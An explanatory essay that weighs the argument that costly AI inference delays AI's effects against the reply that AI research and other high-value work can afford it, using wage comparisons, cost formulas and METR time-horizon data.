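# Whether high-value work and AI research can bear the cost of expensive AI inference

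## What is the cost objection to short AI timelines, and what is the reply?

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. People with short timelines expect AI that can do most human intellectual work within a few years. Most of the dispute over these forecasts is about ability, but part is about money. The cost objection is that an AI system that can do a person's job may cost more to run than the person earns, in which case its arrival may change little until it gets cheaper. One reply, the high-value reply, is that some work is worth far more than an ordinary wage, above all the research that AI companies do to improve their own systems. High prices would then delay the replacement of ordinary workers without delaying AI progress.

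### Why better work from an AI costs more

An AI company trains a model once, then runs it every time someone gives it a task. Running the trained model is called inference. Language models, the kind behind chatbots, read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. A model writes one token at a time, and each token takes another pass through its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The computing power ("compute") needed for an answer is therefore roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

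Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an essay by the Oxford researcher Toby Ord, turns this into a formula for all the compute a model uses in its lifetime:

total compute ≈ N × D + post-training + d × N × I

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in the training text, d the number of answers the model gives and I the number of tokens per answer. With Ord's rough figures for a model like GPT-4 (a trillion parameters, ten trillion training tokens, a thousand tokens per answer), the compute used to run the model overtakes that of the main training run after ten billion answers. Well beyond that point, when running the model accounts for nearly all the compute, making every answer ten times longer raises the total nearly tenfold, but making one answer even a million times longer barely changes it. A company can therefore afford much longer answers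 on a few tasks long before it can afford them on every task.

An AI company's own cost per token can be much lower than the list price it charges outside customers. In *why compute might get 10x more expensive* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Anthropic's margin on inference for its Fable models is probably more than 80%. At an 80% margin, a job that costs a customer $100 costs Anthropic about $20 to run, though Patel notes that the margin on each additional chip may be lower.

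For several years developers improved their models mainly by training bigger ones on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that scored higher on a hard mathematics test the more compute it used on each problem. o1 uses the extra compute to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. Developers can also run many copies of a model on the same problem and take a majority vote, or give each copy part of the work. All of these methods use more tokens, which makes inference more expensive. Noam Brown, in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026), argues that performance increasingly depends on this spending, and that a single benchmark score hides this.

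According to Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a revised version of the essay, increasing inference compute tenfold can help as much as increasing training compute three- to tenfold, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

The levelling off is clear in AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor. The research organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's time, that the agent completes half the time. Ord used METR's data in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) to see what a longer horizon costs. For people, cost rises roughly in proportion to task length, so an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each agent, however, reaches a point where spending 10% more lengthens its horizon by only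 1%. Ord also estimated the agents' hourly cost, meaning what an agent costs for work that takes a person one hour, however long the agent itself runs. The estimates ranged from under a dollar to several hundred dollars.

### The cost objection in three steps

1. The first AI able to do a given job may cost more to run than the worker who does it now.
2. While that is so, employers will keep the worker.
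3. Large effects on the economy and on society therefore wait until the price of that ability falls below the wage.

Ord's essay for Forethought gives the reason for the first step. If developers had reached human-level AI through bigger training runs alone, Ord would have expected it to cost much less than human labour. Its owners could have put it to work at once and spent the profits on chips to run more copies, which would have earned more profit. Relying on more inference interrupts this loop, because each tenfold increase in the compute used for an answer can raise the cost of using the system by up to ten times. Ord therefore argues that human-level AI may initially cost more than the people it could replace. AI is also far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it makes most sense to compare their costs one job at a time.

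Expensive inference raises the price of each task and also limits how many tasks AI can do. The chips used to train a model can run many copies of it as soon as training ends; Ord cites an estimate of "millions" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. If each copy needs a hundred times the compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. Ord sees an advantage in this, since safety researchers could study such systems, and political leaders could see demonstrations of them, before they had any transformative effect.

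The length of the wait in step three depends on the cost ratio (the inference cost of a task divided by the cost of having a person do it) and on how fast the price of a given ability falls. In an invented example, a worker costs an employer $50 an hour and an agent needs $500 of inference to do the same work, so the cost ratio is ten. If the price of that ability halves every year, the agent becomes cheaper than the worker after a little more than three years. If it falls by two thirds every year, the wait is about two years. The objection therefore implies a delay, which is short unless the cost ratio is very large or prices fall slowly. In the later article, Ord worries that the gap could widen, because hourly costs seemed to be rising along with time horizons. The record-setting agents would then be like Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but are poor evidence of what is practical.

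### The high-value reply and its premises

The reply grants that the first capable systems may cost more than a typical worker. It then needs four premises:

1. Some buyers gain far more from a finished task than a typical wage.
2. AI companies are such buyers when the task is AI research.
3. The money they spend on AI agents for research produces research progress.
4. That progress, and not the mass replacement of workers, sets the timelines that matter most.

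If the first two premises are true, some employers will pay for AI even while it costs more than ordinary labour. If the last two are also true, their spending will be enough to cause the important changes. The argument depends on all four premises. For example, an AI company might willingly pay for a thousand artificial researchers but find that they produce little, or that they produce many ideas but there are too few chips left to test them.

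Wages give a rough idea of how much the value of AI work differs between buyers. In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 interview, the independent researcher Carl Shulman notes that millions of Americans earn more than $100 an hour and a few earn more than $1,000, including new researchers at OpenAI. An advanced AI chip cost about $30,000 at the time, equal to 300 hours' pay at $100 an hour. Shulman assumes that one chip has roughly the computing power of a human brain. The cost objection is that the first capable systems will need far more computing power than that. If matching one worker takes a hundred chips, the hardware costs $3 million. Running day and night, the system would take about three and a half years to earn that back at $100 an hour, excluding electricity, or about four months at $1,000 an hour. It would therefore be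 a bargain as a replacement for a top AI researcher, provided it can do the researcher's job, even if it is poor value as a replacement for a professional earning $100 an hour.

### Where the reply came from

Parts of the reply predate Ord's essay. Tom Davidson, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a model of how fast AI might improve as it neared human level, and presented the draft in March 2023 (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). A note in the accompanying post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), gives several reasons to expect AI research to be automated before the rest of the economy. There is plenty of data for writing code, the work rarely requires handling physical objects, and researchers know their own tasks and face few barriers to using AI on them. AI research also "will be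 a very valuable part of the economy" by the time human-level AI is close, a reason similar to the second premise. Davidson also thinks companies may prefer to use their best systems to improve AI rather than sell them.

In the *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), Davidson argues that the price of running AI will be low, and so sets it aside. Davidson reasons that a chip rented for $1 an hour performs about 10^14 operations a second, and a common estimate for the human brain is 10^15, so matching the brain's computing costs about $10 an hour. Davidson acknowledges in a footnote that the first AI able to do a valuable task may be very expensive, with the price falling later. In that case, Davidson says, one should track when automation becomes profitable instead of when it becomes possible. This concedes the main point of the cost objection, which Ord made two years later. Davidson's definitions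 also partly allow for the objection, since AI can "readily" perform a task only if using it would be profitable within a year's work.

Davidson credits Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas, and Shulman's own version is closer to the reply. Shulman told Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)* (2023), that "AIs wind up being applied where the returns are highest", and that returns are especially high in AI software at first. Better software can improve the output of every chip a company already has, while a better chip design helps only chips made afterwards. Shulman also expected that thousands of runs of a weaker model might be needed to equal one human worker, an early description of using more inference to get more ability.

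Even so, Shulman assumed that those runs would be cheap. Much of the case for research progress in that interview depends on AI doing a huge number of useful things because each costs so little, and expensive inference weakens that case. Patel also raised the possibility that a handful of exceptional people produce most breakthroughs, so that automating everyone else's work would add little. Shulman thought there was "a lot of truth" in the general point about bottlenecks. The stronger the bottlenecks are, the more of the benefit comes only when AI can do the whole job.

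Ord's essay contains parts of the reply as well as the objection. Ord notes that people with more money will be able to buy better answers, and that a user can spend a thousand times the normal amount on one hard problem. He also describes how inference could shorten timelines if a company lets a model work at great length, trains a new model to produce the same results directly, and repeats the process. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, and after 40 days its network played at about the level of a human professional without searching through possible moves. The developer pays for the long thinking during training, and users then get the ability cheaply. In the high-value reply, a company instead pays for agents to do research, but both approaches treat costly inference as an investment. In the October 2025 version, Ord added that nobody had yet seen AI companies make the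 method work for language models, which "should give pause".

### Three milestones

Whether the reply succeeds depends on which event the timeline is for. People often use "advanced AI" to refer to three different events, and cost matters differently for each.

**Automated AI research** is the point at which AI systems do the work of an AI company's human researchers. Only a few companies need to be able to pay for it. The effect begins before automation is complete. Shulman told Patel that the point to watch for is when AI contributes about as much to progress as the human staff do.

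Davidson defines **superintelligence** as AI that very significantly surpasses people at practically all cognitive tasks. This definition concerns ability, so a system could meet it even if it cost thousands of dollars an hour. Price matters indirectly, by limiting how much research goes into building such a system and how many people can use it.

**Economy-wide automation with much faster growth** is the most demanding. Davidson defines transformative AI as AI that causes a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, for instance by raising economic growth about tenfold. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman describes an economy that doubles within months as robots and factories build more robots and factories. For this, AI has to compete with ordinary wages, not only the pay of top engineers. There must also be enough chips to do the work of everyone AI replaces, which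 the *Takeoff speeds report* treats separately from whether AI can do the work at all. Even without a cost problem, Davidson expected deployment to take many years because of regulation, caution and slow organisational change.

The reply that high-value work can bear the cost of expensive inference could be right about automated research and wrong about the wider economy. A company might pay $1,000 an hour for an artificial researcher while a call centre kept its human staff because they were cheaper. How much later the call centre automates depends partly on what the artificial researchers work on. If they find ways to run the same models on fewer chips, the call centre will be able to afford automation sooner, but it may not if they mostly find ways to get better results by using more inference.

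## When is it worth paying more for an AI than for a person?

A company that can hire someone to do a job will not pay more than that person's wage for an AI that does exactly the same work, however valuable the work is. Suppose a law firm charges a client $2,000 for a contract that a junior lawyer drafts for $300. An AI that drafts the same contract equally well and equally fast is worth at most $300 to the firm, because at any higher price the firm would do better to use the lawyer. The high-value reply therefore holds only if the work is valuable and there is a reason why a person at the usual wage would not do it just as well.

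### The most a buyer should pay

Call the value of the AI's result A, the value of the person's result H and the price of using the AI C. Hiring the person leaves the buyer with H − w, and using the AI leaves A − C. The AI is the better choice when

C < w + (A − H)

The limit is the wage plus whatever extra the AI's result is worth. If the law firm's client would pay $500 more to have the contract today, and only the AI can finish today, the limit rises from $300 to $800. If the firm can't find a lawyer, it would otherwise have to turn the client away, so it should pay up to the full $2,500.

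Paying more for an AI than for a person isn't justified when people who can do the work are easy to find. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that runs of OpenAI's model on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of unfamiliar games, cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, while human testers received roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. Even the cheapest run would have paid for more than 1,300 human attempts. The runs were useful for measuring the model, but nobody who only wanted the games played would have bought them.

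### Scarce people and large stakes

AI research is the clearest case of work where employers cannot find enough qualified people. Shulman's 2024 figure for new researchers at OpenAI was more than $1,000 an hour, and some researchers are paid far more. In the summer of 2025, the New York Times reported that Meta had hired the researcher Matt Deitke for about $250 million over four years, which is about $25,000 an hour at 2,500 working hours a year.

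Pay like this can make sense because so much depends on a researcher's choices. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computing power for experiments, and one researcher would get 1% more out of it than the next best candidate, that researcher is worth $10 million a year more. So the value of the output affects the limit only when the AI and the person differ in how well they do the work, and the more valuable the output, the more that difference is worth. An AI that was 1% better than a call-centre worker would be worth only a few hundred dollars a year more.

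The highest salaries are still a poor guide to what companies would generally pay for AIs that do research. An AI that works at the level of an ordinary engineer competes with ordinary engineers. Only an AI with the judgement of the best researchers could command as high a price as they do. Even then, the thousandth copy would be worth less than the first, because all the copies would need chips to test their ideas and many of the ideas would overlap.

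Competition for chips can also raise the price of AI. Ralph Cerchione, in *Invaluable Inference*, argues that AI may become "too valuable to do your job, even if it can", because companies and governments will use scarce computing power for research and strategy before they use it to replace cheap labour. This is a commentator's prediction, but it follows from the inequality above if chips are scarce enough, because the buyers with the highest price limits can outbid the rest.

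### Speed, numbers and better results

A company can start thousands of AI agents on a problem in an afternoon, while hiring that many specialists would take more than a year. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid motion can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for a solution since 2000. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents running at once found a solution 88 hours after the effort began, showing that the equations can break down. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens.

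OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) gave an outside estimate in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculating that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote across every problem they tried would cost $15 million at the list price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share would cost $6.5 million at the same price. The model the agents used was unreleased and had no list price, and OpenAI's own cost per token was probably lower than a customer's would have been.

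OpenAI spent $6.5 million, more than the prize was worth, and does not intend to claim it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had heard rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem and was "curious if ours could do it too." Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had worked on closely related problems for almost a year. To match its rival, OpenAI needed a result within days, and no number of newly hired mathematicians could have promised that. Most of what it bought was evidence of how good its model was. A university would have had much less reason to spend the money this way.

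An AI may also find something that people have looked for and missed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate for a US government standard and had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, took about 60 hours to find, develop and check the attack, at a list price of about $100,000. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million.

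At $120 an hour, $100,000 buys about 830 hours of a person's work, or roughly five months. No one can know whether five more months of human work would have found the flaw. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) says that the attack extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics, so a specialist might well have found it eventually. The same post argues that the remedy leaves little reason to use HAWK, because it makes the scheme less efficient and efficiency was its whole attraction. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the attack saved no one any money on the day Anthropic published it. Its value is in avoiding the cost of replacing the signature scheme after banks and browsers had adopted it, which would be far more than $100,000.

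### The cost of an accepted result

A buyer does not pay only for the attempts that work. If each attempt costs c in inference and v to check, and succeeds with probability p, the buyer needs 1/p attempts on average, so the expected cost of an accepted result is

(c + v) / p

Suppose an attempt costs $50, an engineer spends $30 worth of time checking it, and 40% of attempts succeed. An accepted result then costs $80 / 0.4 = $200. If the engineer costs $120 an hour and would need two hours to do the task alone, the engineer's result costs $240, so the AI is $40 cheaper. The AI loses this advantage if checking takes twice as long, which raises its cost to $275, or if the success rate falls below a third.

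The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. A more cautious buyer could try the AI once and, if it fails, give the task to the engineer. This costs $80 plus 60% of $240, or $224 on average, which is still less than the $240 for using the engineer alone. In general, a single attempt is worth making whenever (c + v) / p is less than the cost of the person, whether or not later attempts would help.

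Inference that costs less per step can cost more in total, because the model may need more steps. In one series of ARC Prize's runs, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at its medium reasoning setting for $48,090, and 62.7% at its highest setting for $26,098.

Checking can cost a large share of the total. In the same project as the HAWK attack, Claude found a faster way to break a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. This also cost about $100,000 and took a week. Researchers could easily check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovered the key, but the AES attack needs far too much data to run, so they had to follow the reasoning. Two of them took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Anthropic estimates that learning the subject, checking the result and writing the paper took several hundred hours. At $120 an hour, 300 hours would cost $36,000,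 and at a senior AI researcher's pay they would cost more than the inference.

Companies leave out the success rate more often than any other number. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main question in at least a decade. The tokens needed to find all ten would cost roughly $2,000 at the list price of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, or about $200 per problem. (Willison took the $2,000 to be the price of each solution, but OpenAI's wording refers to the total.) An early version of GPT-6 Astra did the work, and that model's list price turned out to be about twice Sol's, so each problem would cost about $400 at that price. None of these figures includes preparing the manuscripts or converting the proofs into a computer-checkable form.

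Willison also pointed out that OpenAI did not report how many problems the model failed to solve. If it failed on 30 problems for each one it solved, at $200 an attempt, each solution would have cost $6,200. That would still be very little for an answer that specialists had wanted for ten years.

These ten results show that AI can do high-value work, but they do not test whether anyone would pay a high price for it, because the price was low. They are better evidence against the first step of the cost objection, because in these cases the first AI able to do the job probably cost less than the people who had been trying to do it.

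Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, measured the success rate directly. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who keeps a website of Paul Erdős's problems, chose the most interesting and difficult ones that were still open. The test consists of 68 statements of these problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The researchers took 50 from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains and produced the other 18. Each of five models had one attempt at each statement, with at most $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the other four models settled none.

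The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, similar to the price OpenAI had reported. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solved problem costs about $10,000 including the failures, and checking adds almost nothing. Bloom chose only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A mathematician who costs $120 an hour would have to finish such a paper in about two weeks to match that price.

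Harder problems cost more. The researchers made further attempts with larger budgets and brought the total to five solved problems, but they spent more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts themselves cost only $47 to $1,384 each.

### How much does a bigger budget buy?

A company might respond to a low success rate by retrying the task repeatedly. The following calculation illustrates how much this can help. Suppose that an agent's chance of success halves with every extra h hours of task length, so that h is its time horizon. Suppose also that each attempt costs a fraction r of what a person would charge for the task, that attempts are independent, and that checking them is free.

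A task of L hours then needs 2^(L/h) attempts on average, and the cost per success is r × 2^(L/h) times the cost of a person. A buyer who will pay k times the wage can use the agent for tasks up to

L = h × log2(k / r)

where log2 is the number of doublings it takes to get from 1 to the number in brackets. If r is 0.03, an attempt costs 3% of what a person would. A buyer who pays no more than the wage (k = 1) can use the agent for tasks of up to about 5.1h. A buyer who pays ten times the wage (k = 10) gets to about 8.4h.

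A tenfold budget therefore adds only 3.3h to the task length, because the number of attempts needed grows quickly. On 8.4h tasks, the agent fails about 332 times for every success. With a new agent that had twice the time horizon, even a buyer who pays no more than the wage could reach 10.1h tasks.

METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. If that continues and r stays the same, a buyer who pays no more than the wage can use AI for the same tasks about five months after the high-paying buyer. This short delay weakens the high-value reply and the cost objection equally, since being willing to pay ten times the wage gets a buyer AI only slightly sooner and everyone else waits only about five months longer.

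The assumption that the chance of success halves at a steady rate comes from an analysis Ord published in 2025. It implies that an agent is as likely to fail in the tenth hour of a task as in the first. Gus Hamilton has since reanalysed METR's data and found that the failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, and Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right. Hamilton describes the fall with a number κ, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and lower if it declines. The estimates are about 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and 0.37 for people, though the data are thin. With this change the limit becomes

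L = h × (log2(k / r))^(1/κ)

The table uses κ = 0.7 for a falling failure rate. For costly checking, it sets the cost of checking each attempt at 20% of what a person would charge for the whole task. The last column converts the gap between the two buyers into months, assuming time horizons double every seven months.

| Assumptions | Longest task at the wage | Longest task at ten times the wage | Head start from paying more |
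|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, free checking | 5.1h | 8.4h | 5 months |
| Constant failure rate, costly checking | 2.1h | 5.4h | 10 months |
| Falling failure rate, free checking | 10.1h | 20.8h | 7 months |
| Falling failure rate, costly checking | 2.9h | 11.2h | 14 months |

With both changes, paying ten times the wage lets the buyer use the agent for tasks almost four times as long. A large budget matters most when results are expensive to check, as is likely in much research. Even so, the head start is only a little over a year.

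The assumption that attempts are independent is harder to defend. Across all of Adamczewski and Bloom's runs, GPT-6 Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four. It made 172 attempts at 56 other problems and solved none. An agent that fails a problem once is likely to fail it again, so the hundredth attempt may add almost nothing to its chance of success. The formula therefore overstates what a buyer gains by paying for more attempts.

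In other ways it is too harsh, because a buyer can do better than repeat the same attempt. They can split a task into parts and check each one before going on. In the first row of the table, an 8.4-hour task costs ten times the wage if the agent has to do it in one go, but only about 0.55 times the wage if it is split into two equal parts that the buyer can check separately. Some research can be divided like this, but often nobody knows what the parts are until the work is nearly done.

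A buyer can also move money towards whatever seems to be working. OpenAI first assigned agents to all the open Millennium Prize problems and some easier ones. Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that result, and passed the most useful findings from group to group. Unlike independent attempts, each stage raised the chance that the next would succeed.

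### What is a proof or a drug worth?

Noam Brown of OpenAI makes the case for expensive inference by asking, in the 2026 lecture slides *RL for LLMs*, how much people would pay for inference that produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis or new life-saving drugs. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was then the most famous open problem in mathematics.

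In November 2026 Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, and the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof (Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Grey Enlightenment complains in *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) that Alpöge has not disclosed how much of Anthropic's computing power the work used. The proof is extraordinarily valuable, but because its cost is unknown, it is not yet an example of someone paying an extraordinary price.

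Drugs are much more expensive to check than proofs. Suppose that it costs $1 million in inference to design a candidate drug and $50 million to test it in patients, and that 10% of candidates succeed. Each successful drug then costs $510 million. Halving the inference cost would save only $5 million per successful drug. But if more inference raised the success rate to 12%, the company could spend up to $11.2 million on inference per candidate before it was worse off. Similarly, an AI company whose experiments cost far more than the agents that propose them can afford very expensive agents if their proposals succeed slightly more often.

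Brown's slides also give a reason to wait, since they suggest that abilities that cost $1 million today might cost $100 next year. A buyer who expects that has to decide how much it is worth to have the result a year sooner. For a drug that would save 1,000 lives a year, it is well worth $1 million. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be just as valid a year later, so the main reason to pay extra for it now is to be first. An AI company has a stronger reason to hurry, because it can use whatever it learns this year to improve the systems that do its research next year.

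## How does the price of AI work compare with wages now?

A buyer's willingness to pay more than a wage matters only if the AI costs more than the worker. Ord estimated in December 2025 that some agents already did. In 2026 a critic on the forum LessWrong also used METR's data and concluded that agents typically cost about 3% as much as people. The results differ mainly because Ord estimated how much a buyer must be prepared to spend on any one task, while the critic looked at what agents cost on the tasks they completed.

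### Ord's estimate

Ord used a chart that METR had published with its evaluation of GPT-5. It shows, on logarithmic axes, the time horizon each agent reaches as its spending limit per task rises. METR's total spending on each model would not have answered the question, because METR wants to find the best result a model can achieve and often lets agents keep working long after they have stopped improving.

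On this chart, all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line. For example, $20 for a one-hour task and $160 for an eight-hour task are both on the $20-an-hour line. Human engineers follow the $120-an-hour line. An agent's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens. Its hourly cost is lowest where the curve touches the cheapest line it reaches, which Ord calls the sweet spot. Before that point, doubling the budget more than doubles the time horizon, and afterward the returns diminish. At the later saturation point, spending 10% more adds only 1% to the horizon.

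At their sweet spots, the agents cost from $0.40 an hour (xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Sonnet 3.5) to $40 an hour (OpenAI's o3), all well below the engineer's $120. They cost far more near their limits. Grok 4's cost rises to $13 an hour, and o3's to $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so the cost per task rises roughly 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, for a task less than three times as long.

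Ord doubted the OpenAI prices, which METR had estimated from those of o1, an older and expensive model, and thought the true costs might be several times lower. At a third of the estimated price, o3 would cost slightly less than the engineer even at its full horizon. Ord claimed only "moderate evidence" for the upward trend in hourly costs, which comes from a small selection of models, and he did not plot hourly cost against release date.

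### The critic's estimate

The critic calculated cost ratios from individual attempts. METR publishes the number of tokens an agent used in each attempt and the cost of having a person do the same task. To estimate the agent's cost, the critic multiplied the tokens by the model's list price, assuming that the model read about half of them and wrote the other half. The estimates were reasonably close for the few tasks where METR had recorded exact costs.

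The critic then selected each model's successful attempts at tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as that model's time horizon. For the best recent models, the median cost ratio was about 3%. It had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

The critic also tested whether expensive successes explained the growth in time horizons, by estimating the longest task each model had at least a 50% chance of completing within a spending cap. The strictest cap was 1/32 of the human cost, or $7.50 for a two-hour task at $120 an hour. Since 2024, horizons had doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was a quarter of the human cost, 1/32 of it, or there was no cap. Some models failed to meet the strictest cap, but enough recent ones met it that progress was almost as fast as without a cap.

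This growth is more than twice as fast as METR's 2025 estimate of one doubling every seven months. If horizons double every three months, a buyer who will pay ten times the wage can use AI for the same tasks only about two to six months before a buyer who will pay no more than the wage. The earlier calculation gave a lead of five to 14 months.

### Why the two estimates differ

Suppose a company lets an agent spend up to $10 on each task, but the agent finishes most tasks for about $1. Ord's method uses the $10 limit, while the critic's uses the $1 typically spent. GPT-5's median cost was $1.29 on the one-to-two-hour tasks it completed, but Ord's method gives it a time horizon in that range only with a budget of more than $10 per task.

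The gap comes from how METR calculates a time horizon. METR fits a curve to an agent's results on tasks of every length, so success on an eight-hour task raises the horizon even if the horizon is only two hours. The critic found that when GPT-5's budget rose above $10, most of the increase in its horizon came from successes on tasks of four to 16 hours. Ord divides a budget large enough for these long tasks by the much shorter horizon. The resulting hourly costs were nine to 64 times the median for agents' successes on tasks near their horizons. Because the errors vary so much between models, even the upward trend could be an artefact.

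The critic's method is better for estimating what an employer would typically pay. But the spending limit matters when an agent fails, because the agent may spend the whole budget before it stops. Suppose GPT-5 fails half the time on 90-minute tasks and spends $10 on each failure. Each success then costs an average of $11.29, including the cost of one failure. An engineer would charge $180 for the same task, so the cost ratio is about 6%. When the critic repeated the calculation with failed attempts included, the median rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which spend heavily even when they fail, but changed little for most other models.

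### What the 3% figure leaves out

The critic acknowledges that agents may succeed mainly on the tasks that are cheap for them. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that cannot tell in advance which tasks an agent will fail will pay for attempts at all of them and then pay a person to do the failed ones.

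The tasks are also simpler than most paid work. They come with clear instructions, need little background knowledge, and have results that a computer can score. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when the scoring considers the overall quality of the work. An agent's code might pass every test and still need hours of changes before a company could use it.

The human times are probably too long as well. The people METR hires to do the tasks have the skills but don't know the project, like a new employee or a freelancer. Someone who already knew the code would often finish sooner, which would raise the agent's cost relative to the human's.

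The critic's figure also excludes the time people spend checking an agent's work. An invented example combines these corrections. A task takes METR's contractors two hours ($240), but an engineer who knows the code can do it in 40 minutes ($80). Each attempt by the agent costs 3% of $240, or $7.20, and an engineer spends 15 minutes ($30) checking it. Half the attempts succeed, so an accepted result takes two attempts on average and costs $74.40, only slightly less than the engineer's $80. Of the $74.40, $60 is for checking and $14.40 is for inference.

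So AI work can cost nearly as much as human work even when inference is cheap. In this example, free inference would bring the total down only to $60. To save more, the company would need an agent that succeeds more often or whose work is easier to check. Failures and checking are therefore an obstacle to automation separate from the cost objection, which is about expensive inference. Spending more on inference would overcome this obstacle only if it improved the results.

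### Longer tasks, or more spending on the same task?

The Alignment Forum post *distinguish between inference scaling and larger tasks use* distinguishes two easily confused causes of rising AI bills, larger tasks and more inference on the same task. An agent that costs 3% as much as a human spends about $7 on a two-hour task and $72 on a 20-hour task. The bill is ten times higher, but the agent still costs 3% as much as a human. If the agent instead spends $72 on the two-hour task, it costs 30% as much as a human, and another tenfold increase would take it well past the human wage.

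The post's charts use invented, illustrative data. Its author suspects that the gains of 2025 came mostly from AI completing longer tasks at a constant ratio of AI cost to human cost. Exceptions include the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where developers probably spent much more relative to the cost of human work. A commenter doubts that the pattern holds for ordinary engineering, where much of the work is discovering what the task is. An agent without an engineer's knowledge of the product and its users may try far more wrong approaches, which would make it cost more as tasks become more complex.

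Ord's figures suggest that both causes contributed. Between GPT-2 and the best models of late 2025, the longest tasks AI could do grew from a few seconds to a few hours, an increase of a few thousandfold. Tokens per task grew about 100,000-fold. Longer tasks therefore explain most of the growth on a logarithmic scale, but the later models also used tens of times more tokens for each hour of human work.

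The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* compares the human time for 289 software and cybersecurity tasks with the fewest tokens any agent needed to complete each one. Token use grows with human time raised to a power between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. At a constant price per token, the cost of using AI relative to human labor would stay the same or fall as tasks get longer.

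AISI also gives rounder figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week-long one. These imply a much steeper rise, with token use growing roughly a thousandfold from a minute to an hour while task length grows 60-fold. The fitted range is probably more reliable, but AISI had not published the full analysis when it gave these numbers. Both sets of figures describe the success that used the fewest tokens among all agents, and a typical attempt uses more.

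In the same study, the best models had an 80% chance of completing cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours, using up to 2.5 million tokens per task. With up to 50 million tokens, they had the same chance of completing tasks that take a person about 14 hours. The token limit was 20 times as high and the tasks were seven times as long, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled.

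Even so, a 100-million-token test by AISI cost only about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. The table uses that rate for AISI's two budgets and $120 an hour for human time.

| Budget per task | Inference cost | Task length at 80% success | Cost of a person | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens | $2 | 2 hours | $240 | 0.9% |
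| 50 million tokens | $43 | 14 hours | $1,680 | 2.5% |

At the larger budget, a model priced five times as high per token would still cost about 13% as much as a person. These figures assume that the agent uses its whole budget, so they would tend to overstate the cost of a typical success in the same way as Ord's.

In AISI's results, time horizons for models released over the past year grew about 60% faster with the 50-million-token budget than with the 2.5-million-token budget, whereas the critic found that spending caps made almost no difference. The results probably differ because the critic's caps rose with the length of the task, while AISI's budgets were fixed. AISI's smaller budget, about $2 per task, is less than 1% of the human cost of a two-hour task, which is much stricter than even the critic's 1/32 cap (about 3%). Very tight limits slow progress, but an employer willing to spend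 3% of the human cost avoids most of the effect.

### Prices in autumn 2026

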